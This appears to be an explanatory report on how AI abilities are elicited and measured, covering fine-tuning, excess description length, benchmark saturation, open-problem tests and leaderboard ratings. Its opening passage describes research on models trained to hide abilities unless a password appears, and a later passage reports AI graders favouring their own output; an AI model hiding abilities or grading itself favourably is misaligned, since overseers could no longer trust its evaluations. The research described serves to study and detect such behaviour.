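The most demanding method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of the task. To compare it with other methods, researchers need models that they know have the abilities being tested. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring the abilities out without it. In their tests, fine-tuning was the most effective method. Including worked examples in the prompt was moderately effective, and adjusting the models' internal activity directly was not effective. The researchers had used training to hide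 the abilities, which may have made it easier for training to bring them back.

With an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance whether the ability is there. If the model fails a task but succeeds after fine-tuning on a thousand examples, the examples may have taught it something new. This is a serious objection to counting fine-tuning as elicitation. Testing the model before fine-tuning can't settle the question, because a model with a hidden ability and a model without the ability may both score zero.

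One way to answer this question is to limit how much training can change the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports experiments that adjusted only a few randomly chosen parameters. Adjusting between 10 and 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap between the original model and one with all its parameters trained. Closing 95 per cent of the gap required adjusting thousands or tens of thousands. If each parameter is 32 bits, a hundred of them can hold 3,200 bits, about as much as 400 characters of plain text. That is very little room to store a new skill, but it may be plenty to make the model use a skill it already has.

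Another way is to look at how much the model needs to learn from the data. Donoway and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call excess description length (EDL). For each training example, they record the model's loss just before it trains on that example. They subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples, and add up the differences:

EDL = Σ (loss on example *i* before training on it − final loss on new examples).

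With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. Suppose two models start by guessing blindly on a test with four options per question, which gives a loss of 2 bits per question. One model's loss drops to 0.1 bits after a single example and stays there. The other's falls steadily to the same level over 1,000 examples. Over those 1,000 examples, the first model has an EDL of about 2 bits and the second about 950. The first model probably had the ability already, and the example only had to show what the user wanted.

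To show how one example could be enough, Donoway and colleagues imagine a learner choosing among *m* equally likely rules. If an example fits only one of them, it removes log₂ *m* bits of uncertainty about the rule, even if the answer itself is just yes or no. With 1,024 rules, that is 10 bits. But the right rule must already be among the learner's candidates.

A new ability usually has many parts, and the model needs examples of all of them. If a task involves 100 concepts and each training example shows one at random, the model needs about 519 examples on average to see them all. In general, *n* concepts take roughly *n* ln *n* examples. Until the model has seen most of the concepts, its performance on new problems stays uneven.

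These models of learning are deliberately simple, but the pattern also appears in real language models. *Bits That Count* applied the measure to several families of them on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. Revealing an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and in many cases a few bits from a single example brought out a large share of the model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

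A fast improvement can still be misleading, because a model may quickly learn to write "The answer is X" and gain credit for the format, as many models did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments with MMLU questions. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. EDL also depends on the training method, so a figure from one set-up doesn't apply directly to another. There will also be intermediate cases, in which a model has already learned most of an ability and the new examples supply the rest.

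For someone assessing the risk from a model, the resources needed to bring out an ability may matter more than what the process is called. People with few resources can make a model good at something dangerous if ten examples are enough, but far fewer people can do so if it takes a large collection of expert data.

### Abilities that a model has before it shows them

It is easier to tell whether an ability was taught or revealed when researchers can watch a model throughout its training. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, did this with small models that draw pictures. In the main experiment, the models trained on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, and were tested on drawing small blue circles, which they had never seen. To pass, a model had to treat size and colour as separate properties and combine them in a new way.

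At many points during training, the researchers asked the model for small blue circles in three ways. The first was the standard prompt, a set of numbers specifying size and colour. The second was an exaggerated prompt, with the colour numbers pushed further towards blue. In the third, they skipped the prompt and added the component for "blue" to the model's internal activity. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

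In every run, the exaggerated prompt and the internal change both began to work after about 6,000 training steps. The standard prompt began to work after about 8,000 steps in some runs and never worked in others. So even the models that eventually responded to the standard prompt could draw small blue circles for about 2,000 steps before they did so when asked that way. Adding "blue" from outside wasn't enough by itself, because the same change failed before about 6,000 steps. The model must have learned something by then that made the change effective.

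Park and colleagues also took the component that processes the prompt from a fully trained model and put it into earlier copies of that model, much as Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns into earlier checkpoints. With this component, the earlier copies could respond to standard prompts from about the same point in training at which the other methods began to work. By then the model had already learned to draw the circles, and in the later steps it was learning to connect the request to that ability.

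Something similar happened with a model that produced photographs of faces. After 2 million training steps, it still couldn't produce women wearing hats in response to standard prompts, but from about 500,000 steps onward, Park and colleagues could get such pictures by changing its internal activity. They caution that most of their evidence comes from simple, artificial pictures. Their experiments show that an ability can exist well before normal prompts reveal it, but not how often this happens in large language models.

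Evidence from language models is harder to interpret. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) studied whether models register what a request requires before they start to answer. They sorted requests into eight types, according to whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something, as a booking does. For example, working out a tip and adding the total to an expense report needs processing and changes a record, but needs no outside information.

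The researchers took four openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and recorded their internal activity at the end of each request. They then trained simple classifiers to extract the three answers from that activity. On 920 new requests, the classifiers got all three right 92.5 to 94.8 per cent of the time, depending on the model. When the researchers asked the models the same questions, with four worked examples, they got all three right only 54 to 69 per cent of the time.

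Choo and colleagues warn that the comparison is uneven. The classifiers had trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the models had a fixed prompt with four examples. The gap therefore doesn't rule out that the models could give the right answers with a different prompt or more training. The categories also follow the researchers' own conventions. "Find a hotel" counts as a request for information even if the person obviously means to book one, and four examples may not be enough to convey rules like that.

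Much of the information is also available in the text of the requests. Classifiers that used only that text got all three answers right 83 to 86 per cent of the time. The internal classifiers had a much larger lead on 220 requests with misleading wording, where they scored 58 to 62 per cent against 36 to 39 per cent for the text-only classifiers. So the models' internal activity contains something beyond the obvious verbal clues. The experiment didn't test whether the models use it when they choose a tool.

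### What academic studies test

Many published studies of AI use neither the best models nor the best ways of asking. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a large database for papers on language models dated between January 2022 and April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates and used a language model to select 18,574 that tested named models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. They then compared the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from a model's results on many benchmarks.

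The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its later and larger Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. In 2025 and early 2026, the best model in nearly a thousand papers was still GPT-3.5 or something older, although this count includes many papers that said only "ChatGPT" and didn't give the version.

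The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18 per cent of the papers with readable full text gave the test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed a date 180 days before publication. The median gap was 14.8 points if they assumed no delay and 3.8 if they assumed a year. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date and had a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.5 points. The papers are behind on every assumption, but perhaps by much less than the headline figure.

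Readers often can't tell how researchers ran the models they tested. Of 1,044 papers that tested models capable of extended reasoning, 2.2 per cent stated in the abstract whether reasoning was switched on, and about 21 per cent did so in the full text. Yet an estimated 52.5 per cent of abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general. A doctor who reads that language models fail at diagnosis may not realise that the researchers tested a small model without reasoning or web search.

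To illustrate how such choices add up, Gringras and Salahshoor started with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software. They calculated that nine downgrades, including an older model, a weaker scaffold and no tools, would reduce it to 9.9 per cent. Only three of the steps come from direct comparisons on that benchmark, and each also involved a change of model. The rest are estimates, and multiplying the steps together assumes that their effects are independent. Small losses do compound, however, and nine steps that each preserve 90 per cent of a model's performance leave only 39 per cent of it.

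Gringras and Salahshoor had also expected papers with negative conclusions about AI to test weaker models than papers with positive ones, but they found no clear difference. They did not repeat any of the studies with a better model, so a particular negative result may still be true of the best models available.

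## Why do standard tests miss abilities that turn up later?

Even a tester who words every prompt well and allows plenty of tokens can overlook an ability. The benchmark may contain no task that requires it, or the model may succeed so rarely that a few attempts all fail. If the model gets nearly every question right, its score can't show how much more the model could do.

### Abilities that nobody wrote a test for

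Dario Amodei, a former vice president of research at OpenAI who co-founded Anthropic, described at a conference how OpenAI discovered some of GPT-3's abilities (news report quoted in Matuschak, 2023, *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*). During training, OpenAI found that the model could speak Italian and write Python code, neither of which the company had anticipated. After the release, it learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript. The model already had this ability before the tweet, so OpenAI's own testing must have missed it. Amodei said that developers have to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do, and he worried that a company could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

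*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), which Amodei co-wrote, pointed out that developers can't predict a model's specific abilities or the inputs it will receive. People who write tests have to guess what users will ask for, and nobody at OpenAI had guessed that users would ask for websites.

Benchmarks still cover only a small part of what people ask AI models to do. For example, the testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index from nine benchmarks in knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The tests are mostly text-based and in English, and none is about codebreaking.

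In autumn 2026, users found that general-purpose models could break historical ciphers. Carter Church, an AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). The letter, two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters, had been ignored in an online archive. The model took six hours, and Church needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September.

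It isn't clear how long this ability had gone unnoticed. The solutions followed the release of more powerful models, which may simply be better at codebreaking. Someone could check by giving the same ciphers to older models, which can't have memorised the solutions because their training data ended before anyone published them. If an older model solved the ciphers, the ability existed before anyone tested for it. GPT-3's ability to make websites is a clearer case, because the same model had it before anyone noticed.

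People are also more likely to publicise successes than failures, so a string of solved ciphers is good evidence that the ability exists but poor evidence of how often models succeed. Tomokiyo's list is better in this respect because it includes the unsolved ciphers. He thinks some of these could stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to help a model solve them.

Developers can write a benchmark for an ability after users discover it, but to write one earlier, they need some reason to expect that a model might succeed. Before September 2026, a benchmark of ciphers that experts had failed to break might have looked like a waste of effort.

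### Abilities that work only occasionally

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of succeeding at a task each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an ability that works once in 1,000 tries, the numbers are:

| Attempts | Chance that all of them fail | Successes, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.1 |
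| 1,000 | 37% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 1,000 |

If a model shows an ability in about one of every thousand attempts, a tester who tries ten times will almost certainly miss it. If a million users each tried once, about a thousand of them would see it.

Benchmarks usually allow only a few attempts at each task. Artificial Analysis runs each task in its Intelligence Index one to five times, and it runs each question in one set of 1,000 only once. A single run per question is enough to estimate the average score on that set, with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, but so few attempts can easily miss rare successes.

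What can a tester conclude after *n* failures and no successes? The usual approach is to find the success rate at which so many failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. This value, called a 95 per cent upper bound, is about 3 per cent after 100 failures and about 0.1 per cent after 3,000. After ten failures, the exact formula gives 26 per cent, so the model might still succeed about a quarter of the time.

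The bound applies only to the prompts that the tester used. Repeating a prompt measures how much the answer varies by chance, not how the model would respond to a different prompt. Some of Park and colleagues' drawing models responded to an exaggerated prompt but never to the standard one. A million more attempts with the standard prompt would have pushed its bound close to zero, even though the models had the ability.

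A tester can support a broader claim by picking prompts at random from a large collection and trying each one once. If all 100 prompts fail, the average success rate across the collection is probably below 3 per cent. But the model might succeed every time on 2 per cent of the prompts and never on the rest, and anyone who knew one of those prompts could use the ability whenever they liked. The result also doesn't apply to kinds of prompts missing from the collection.

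A small sample of problems can easily mislead testers about what a model can do. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 of the open mathematical problems it had given to a model, or roughly 9 per cent of about 4,000. Someone who had picked ten of the 4,000 at random would have had a 38 per cent chance of picking none of the 372, and might have concluded that the model couldn't do research mathematics.

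Repeated attempts are not always independent. If the software that extracts the answers has a fault, every attempt may fail for the same reason, and the tester learns no more from a thousand failures than from one. Repeating a prompt also adds little when the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token, is low. Artificial Analysis generally sets it to zero for models that don't reason before answering.

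When the right answer is short, testers can calculate the model's chance of giving it by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token. This lets them detect rare successes without sampling, which would take about three million attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of producing a one-in-a-million success. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that when models learn to add, the probability of the right answer climbs from something like one in a million to one in 100,000 and then to one in 1,000, long before the sudden improvement. The method doesn't work for websites or long proofs, because testers would have to add up the probabilities of too many acceptable versions.

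An ability that works once in 1,000 tries is useful mainly to people who can check answers automatically, because they can run the model 3,000 times and keep whatever passes. These people include attackers, who can usually tell when a break-in has worked.

### Tests that run out of hard questions

A model that answers every question on a test correctly may be only just good enough to do so, or capable of far more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's scores as 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4 (a set of very hard mathematics problems), 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 per cent on ExploitBench. A better model could hardly improve on these scores.

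Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, from its index in September for this reason. New tests can also become saturated quickly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic can already do most of the basic tasks in an early version of its robotics test, and that Artificial Analysis is working on harder ones.

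Mistakes in the answer key can lower the highest meaningful score below 100 per cent. If 5 per cent of the key's answers are wrong, a model that always gives the right answer scores 95 per cent. A model that scores 97 per cent must be reproducing some of the mistakes, perhaps because it saw the key in training.

Humanity's Last Exam was designed to remain useful as models improved. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published it in January 2025, with questions from specialists in a wide range of academic subjects. The organisers tried each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Experts then reviewed the remaining questions. The leading models of the time all scored below 10 per cent on the finished exam, and GPT-4o scored about 3 per cent.

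Those first scores were low partly because of how the organisers had chosen the questions. A model with no chance on half of the proposed questions and an even chance on the other half would average 25 per cent on all of them. If the organisers reject every question it gets right on one try, they remove a quarter of the questions, and its expected score on the rest falls to 17 per cent. An equally good model that knew different things would lose less from the filtering. Later models had not taken part in the filtering, so some of their improvement over the first scores may have come from this. The low scores did show that there were many expert questions the models of 2024 couldn't answer, but not how much expert knowledge those models had.

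The exam soon became too easy for the main rankings to keep using its original form. The Intelligence Index now uses HLE-Diamond, a version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on it, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis.

Testers can also learn more from easy questions by scoring them more strictly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four related ones. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, and at least one right in every group, so those measures barely distinguished them. When models had to get all four right to earn credit, the same five scored between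 80.5 and 92.4 per cent. The stricter rule reveals differences in reliability on easy tasks, but testers still need harder tasks to find out whether a model can do something harder.

### Setting problems that the testers can't solve

Whoever writes an ordinary exam needs to know the answers, which limits how hard the questions can be. The limit disappears when an answer is much easier to check than to find, as is often the case with ciphers. A wrong key normally turns a long message into nonsense, so a key that produces two dozen lines of coherent text about the positions of French troops is almost certainly right. Church could therefore recognise a solution that he couldn't have found so quickly himself, though he also asked Tomokiyo to verify it.

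Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* uses the same idea in mathematics. Its problems had no known solution when Epoch set them, but a computer program can check any proposed solution. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. There are far too many possible grids to try them all, but to check one that a model proposes, the program only has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows, which a computer can do quickly.

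Epoch AI chooses problems that mathematicians care about, whereas the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam choose questions because models fail at them. Epoch AI asks contributors how many mathematicians have seriously tried to solve each problem, and the answers range from 2–4 to 50–100. Contributors also guess how long the best-qualified person would need for an even chance of solving it. These measures of difficulty are rough, but a solution matters to mathematicians whether or not other models can also find one.

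Many important results are proofs that something is true in every case, which a short program can't check the way it can check an object like a grid. Mathematicians can write these proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the ones before. The person assessing the proof doesn't have to understand it, but they do have to make sure that the statement in Lean means the same as the original problem, because a correct proof of a slightly different statement would also pass. That can take care, but it is usually much less work than following a long argument.

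The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is an example of a problem that no exam could have included with a stored answer. It concerns polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. On a cube, the shortest route along the edges from one corner to another never needs more than three edges. The original Hirsch conjecture was that the shortest route on a shape with *n* sides in *d* dimensions never needs more than *n* − *d* edges, which for the cube is 6 − 3 = 3. Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos disproved the original conjecture in 2010 with a shape that needed 1.05(*n* − *d*) edges.

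That left a weaker conjecture, that some polynomial in *n* and *d* is always large enough. Experts disagreed about whether it was true, and an online collaboration that the mathematician Gil Kalai started in 2010 didn't settle it. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published an AI-written disproof, along with a proof of another conjecture that Kalai had chosen for a later online project (Kalai 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). The disproof is 57 pages long and Lean has checked it (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*). A year earlier, an examiner who put the conjecture on a test would have had to guess whether it was true to write the answer key.

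Open problems have shown far more about what AI can do in mathematics than saturated tests could. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. In November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models. Nobody could have predicted this from a score of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, because a model could get the same score without being able to solve any famous open problem.

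The evidence suggests that AI can do well on more than just problems that a single counterexample can settle, which are often easier to check. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Counterexamples also made up 21 per cent of the 372 results that OpenAI published in October.

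A model that solves an open problem is very unlikely to have remembered the answer or guessed it by luck. Failure is only weak evidence that a model lacks ability, because the problem may be too hard for anyone to solve, or the statement it is trying to prove may be false. Once someone publishes a solution, later models may train on it, so their success on the same problem could come from memory.

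It can also be hard to tell from a published success how to get similar results from the model. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the October results came with the prompts. They estimate that an average result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, many times what testers usually allow for one question on Humanity's Last Exam. An ordinary user with the same model might therefore not see this ability at all.

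### Work that needs human judgement

Most professional work can't be checked by anything like Lean. A research report can be accurate and still ask the wrong question or bury its most important finding. To assess such work, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and struggle to identify the key findings.

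The grading also found a gap between two models that score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of the employee standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Tests with clear right answers seem to have missed something that mattered for these tasks. The comparison covers only one organisation's work, though, and other employers might rank the two models differently.

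Human graders can recognise work worse than their own, but they may not recognise judgement better than theirs. If a model proposed an unusual experiment that would have worked, graders who thought it pointless would still mark it down. In mathematics, a proof could show that the model was right. When the graders' opinion is the only evidence, the test can't reliably measure ability much above their level.

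Using AI models as graders doesn't remove this difficulty. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long business projects from Artificial Analysis, uses AI graders. For part of the grading, a model marks each requirement on a list as met or not met. A brilliant idea that isn't on the list earns no credit in this part. The model also sees only the submitted work, not the source files, so it can't check whether a figure matches its source.

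In another part, a model compares two submissions and picks the one with the better analysis. This leaves room for unexpected ideas if the grader can recognise their value. But Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Artificial Analysis tries to reduce such bias by using models from three companies as graders, which helps if each model favours its own style. All three could still overlook the same strength.

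Testers can check some judgements by waiting for the outcome. If a model predicts which of two experiments will succeed, researchers can run both and check the prediction, regardless of what they expected. This is slower and more expensive than using an answer key, and it can't settle some questions, such as which of five true findings a report should have put first.

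## Why do many users not notice that models have improved?

Testers look for new abilities, but most users only want help with whatever they are doing. Lovely (2025) argued in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* that this was why many people believed AI had stopped improving. The essay appeared in TIME in January 2025, after weeks of headlines about a slowdown. OpenAI had just announced o3, a model with record scores on several difficult benchmarks, and many mainstream news sites hadn't mentioned it.

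Lovely wrote that in June 2023 the best model barely beat chance on the hardest set of graduate-level science questions. By September 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored higher than human experts. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the top score rose from 4.4 to about 72 per cent in a year. Few people do either kind of work, so most could not see the improvement for themselves, but anyone could see that chatbots still miscounted the letters in "strawberry".

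Lovely had only recently come round to this view. In The Obsolete Newsletter, he admitted having written in June 2024 that models had improved only marginally since GPT-4. Later events have largely supported his change of mind. Some of the biggest advances of 2026 were solutions to open mathematical problems and historical ciphers, which hardly anyone asks a chatbot to work on. He also feared that policymakers would ignore progress they couldn't see, but not all of them have, since the UN now has a scientific panel on AI.

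Users may not notice an improvement if they ask only for things older models could already do, cannot judge an expert answer, use a weaker model than the best available, or notice mistakes more than gains.

### What people ask chatbots to do

The difference between models used to be obvious to anyone. Asterisk's *Growing Up Overnight* (2023) shows how four models released between 2016 and 2022 continued the phrase "It was the best of times". The oldest added a remark about airlines, while the newest, a version of GPT-3.5, recited the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* and explained it. But once a model can write a clear email, people who want an email will notice less difference when they use a better one.

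To find out what people do ask for, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from individual accounts and took one message from each. A language model sorted the messages into 24 categories, so no person had to read them. The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, then grouped the categories into broader topics. By mid-2025, the largest were:

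| Topic | Share of messages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | How-to advice, tutoring, health and fitness |
| Writing | 24% | Editing, translation, emails |
| Seeking information | 24% | Facts, products, recipes |
| Multimedia | just over 7% | Making or analysing images |
| Technical help | about 5% | Programming, calculation, data analysis |

In about two-thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied. Programming made up only 4.2 per cent of messages over the whole period. In June 2025, 73 per cent of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. The share of work messages kept falling until at least December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that guidance, writing and information were still the leading uses in August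 2026.

These figures probably understate technical work. They leave out business accounts, and many programmers have moved to separate coding tools, which may be why technical help fell from 12 to 5 per cent of messages in a year. They also count messages rather than people, so the share of users who have tried programming may be far higher than 4.2 per cent. Questions on familiar topics can also be difficult, and a request for health advice can be as hard as anything in a medical exam.

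There is more direct evidence that ordinary models already handle most everyday requests. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to 28 models about topics of their own choice. A language model read the transcripts and judged that 92.6 per cent of the conversations had achieved their purpose. By that measure, a perfect model could have improved on only about one conversation in fourteen. However, both the language model and the participants may have missed errors.

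People find new uses, but slowly. Six months after signing up, ChatGPT users send 50 per cent more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first month, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The number of kinds of task could not have fallen, because it counts every kind a person has ever tried. Chatterji and colleagues also found that people sent more messages the longer they had used ChatGPT. They thought this was partly because the models had improved and partly because users were still discovering what existing models could do.

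### Choosing between models without knowing which is which

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users said they liked it less than its predecessor, GPT-4o. Newport reports in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that more than 4,000 signed a petition to bring GPT-4o back. An anonymous developer then built a website to find out which model people preferred when they didn't know which was which.

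VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes a site where visitors saw two answers to the same prompt and picked one, for 5, 10 or 20 rounds. The developer told both models to give short answers without formatting, because formatting would have made them easy to tell apart. A slight majority of the people who posted their results on social media preferred GPT-5, but this is weak evidence because they may not be typical. The developer also used the version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason before it answers, so the test left out one of the model's main advantages.

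Petrova and colleagues ran a more careful comparison. Paid participants sent the same messages to two anonymous models at once, and had to send at least three before voting. Grok 4 and the older Grok 3 scored so closely that their uncertainty ranges overlapped. Participants called the overall result a tie in only 10 per cent of comparisons. But when asked which model had done the task better, people aged 18 to 34 called it a tie 32 per cent of the time, and those over 55 did so 39 per cent of the time. Ties would probably be rarer between models picked at random, because the researchers' software more often paired closely matched models.

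Larger improvements do show up in human comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports that human testers preferred that model to GPT-4o on 56.8, 57.0 and 63.2 per cent of queries in three comparisons. But one person could easily miss a difference of this size. In ten rounds, someone who prefers the newer model's answer 57 per cent of the time has a 22 per cent chance of picking the older model more often and a 22 per cent chance of a draw.

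Researchers can miss such differences too, and a study that finds no clear winner may have been too small to detect one. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that most comparisons in large sets of human preferences had small margins, which take far more votes to detect than researchers usually collect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a preference, a standard test needs about 400 votes if the preference is 57 per cent and about 4,900 if it is 52 per cent.

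### How a leaderboard turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now simply Arena, collects votes on a much larger scale. Anyone can enter a prompt on its website, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Arena then uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used in sport, to turn the votes into ratings. If two models have ratings *a* and *b*, the first model's expected score against the second is

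1 / (1 + 10^(−(*a* − *b*)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as ½. The method looks for ratings at which each model's predicted total score, over all its contests, matches the total it actually got. This gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one, and it can compare models that have never met. It does assume that preferences are consistent, so that a model which beats a second model, which in turn beats a third, should also beat the third.

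*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used this method to measure how much Arena's models had improved. The average rating rose from 823 in May 2023 to 1,067 in August 2024. For two models with exactly those ratings, the 244-point gap gives the newer one an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.61)), or about 80 per cent. So people noticed the improvement when they compared old and new answers side by side, which they rarely do in ordinary use.

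A rating gap measures how often people prefer one model to another, not how much more it can do. Suppose a new model ties with an old one on nine requests out of ten and wins the tenth, a hard problem that the old model can't solve. Its expected score is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 points. If hard problems made up one request in a hundred, the lead would be about 3 points.

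When both answers are good enough, voters can choose based on style. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, Grok 3 came second for task performance but eighth for communication style. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the overall favourite but ranked 13th on HELM, a set of technical benchmarks. Length may also matter, since a voter who doesn't check the details can mistake a long answer for a thorough one. A developer can therefore gain votes by changing how a model writes without making it more capable.

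Developers can also gain by choosing which scores to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and release only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. The researchers, several of whom worked at Cohere, also tried the method themselves. Cohere's own models compete on Arena. Two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

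The gap between the identical copies was pure chance, and well within the margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. But a company that can pick its best result benefits from chance. With a margin of 21 points, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. More votes after the release would shrink this error, but they wouldn't remove the advantage of having picked the version that best suits Arena's voters.

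Companies can also train their models on the prompts that Arena voters write. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test with similar prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. Someone who switches to a new model because of its Arena rating may therefore notice no improvement on their own work.

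### Can people rank minds above their own level?

In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, Goedecke thinks that users would stop noticing improvements even if models kept getting smarter. It is easy to tell when someone understands less than you do, because you can see them getting confused, but if they understand more, a remark you can't follow might be brilliant or nonsense.

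He compares this to chess. Computer programs from the early 1980s could already beat him. Without an objective measure of chess ability, he would have seen programs improve until they won every game and then seem to stop, even though modern programs have about twice the rating of those from the 1980s. On this view, users should see rapid progress until a model overtakes them in some subject, and a plateau after that.

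The argument works only where people can't check the result. Even a beginner can watch two chess programs play each other and see which one wins. A user who can't write software can still see whether a program runs and does what they wanted, and some other answers are also much easier to check than to find. Goedecke judges models by giving them programming problems he is working on. The general opinion of GPT-5 was poor at its launch. Three months later, he preferred its coding version to a rival, Claude Sonnet 4.5, because it solved more of his hard problems, but he needed months of real work to reach that judgment.

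Running a program is only a partial check, though, because a program that works may still contain a security flaw or be hard to change later. Many other requests have no quick test. Someone who asks for pension advice may not find out for decades whether it was good.

People who can't judge an answer may also overrate older models. A journal editor commenting on Newport's essay wrote that they could quickly recognise AI-generated articles in their own field as rubbish, while those in other fields often seemed good at a glance. Petrova and colleagues cite research by Hosking and colleagues showing that people rating answers give too little weight to factual errors and favour assertiveness. If an older model gives a confident wrong answer and a newer one gives the right answer, a reader who can't tell which is right sees no progress.

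### Weaker models and familiar mistakes

Some people form their opinion of AI from a model that is well behind the best. When ChatGPT switched to GPT-5, it began using a router to choose a model for each request. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* explains that the router sends some requests to a model that reasons first and others to one that doesn't, and that it moves people to smaller "mini" models when they reach their usage limits. Two people who have both tried GPT-5 may therefore have used models with very different abilities.

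Employers can also limit which models people use. The journal editor could use only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o for certain work tasks, because those were the models in the employer's subscription. Cases like these show how someone can miss an improvement, but not how common this is.

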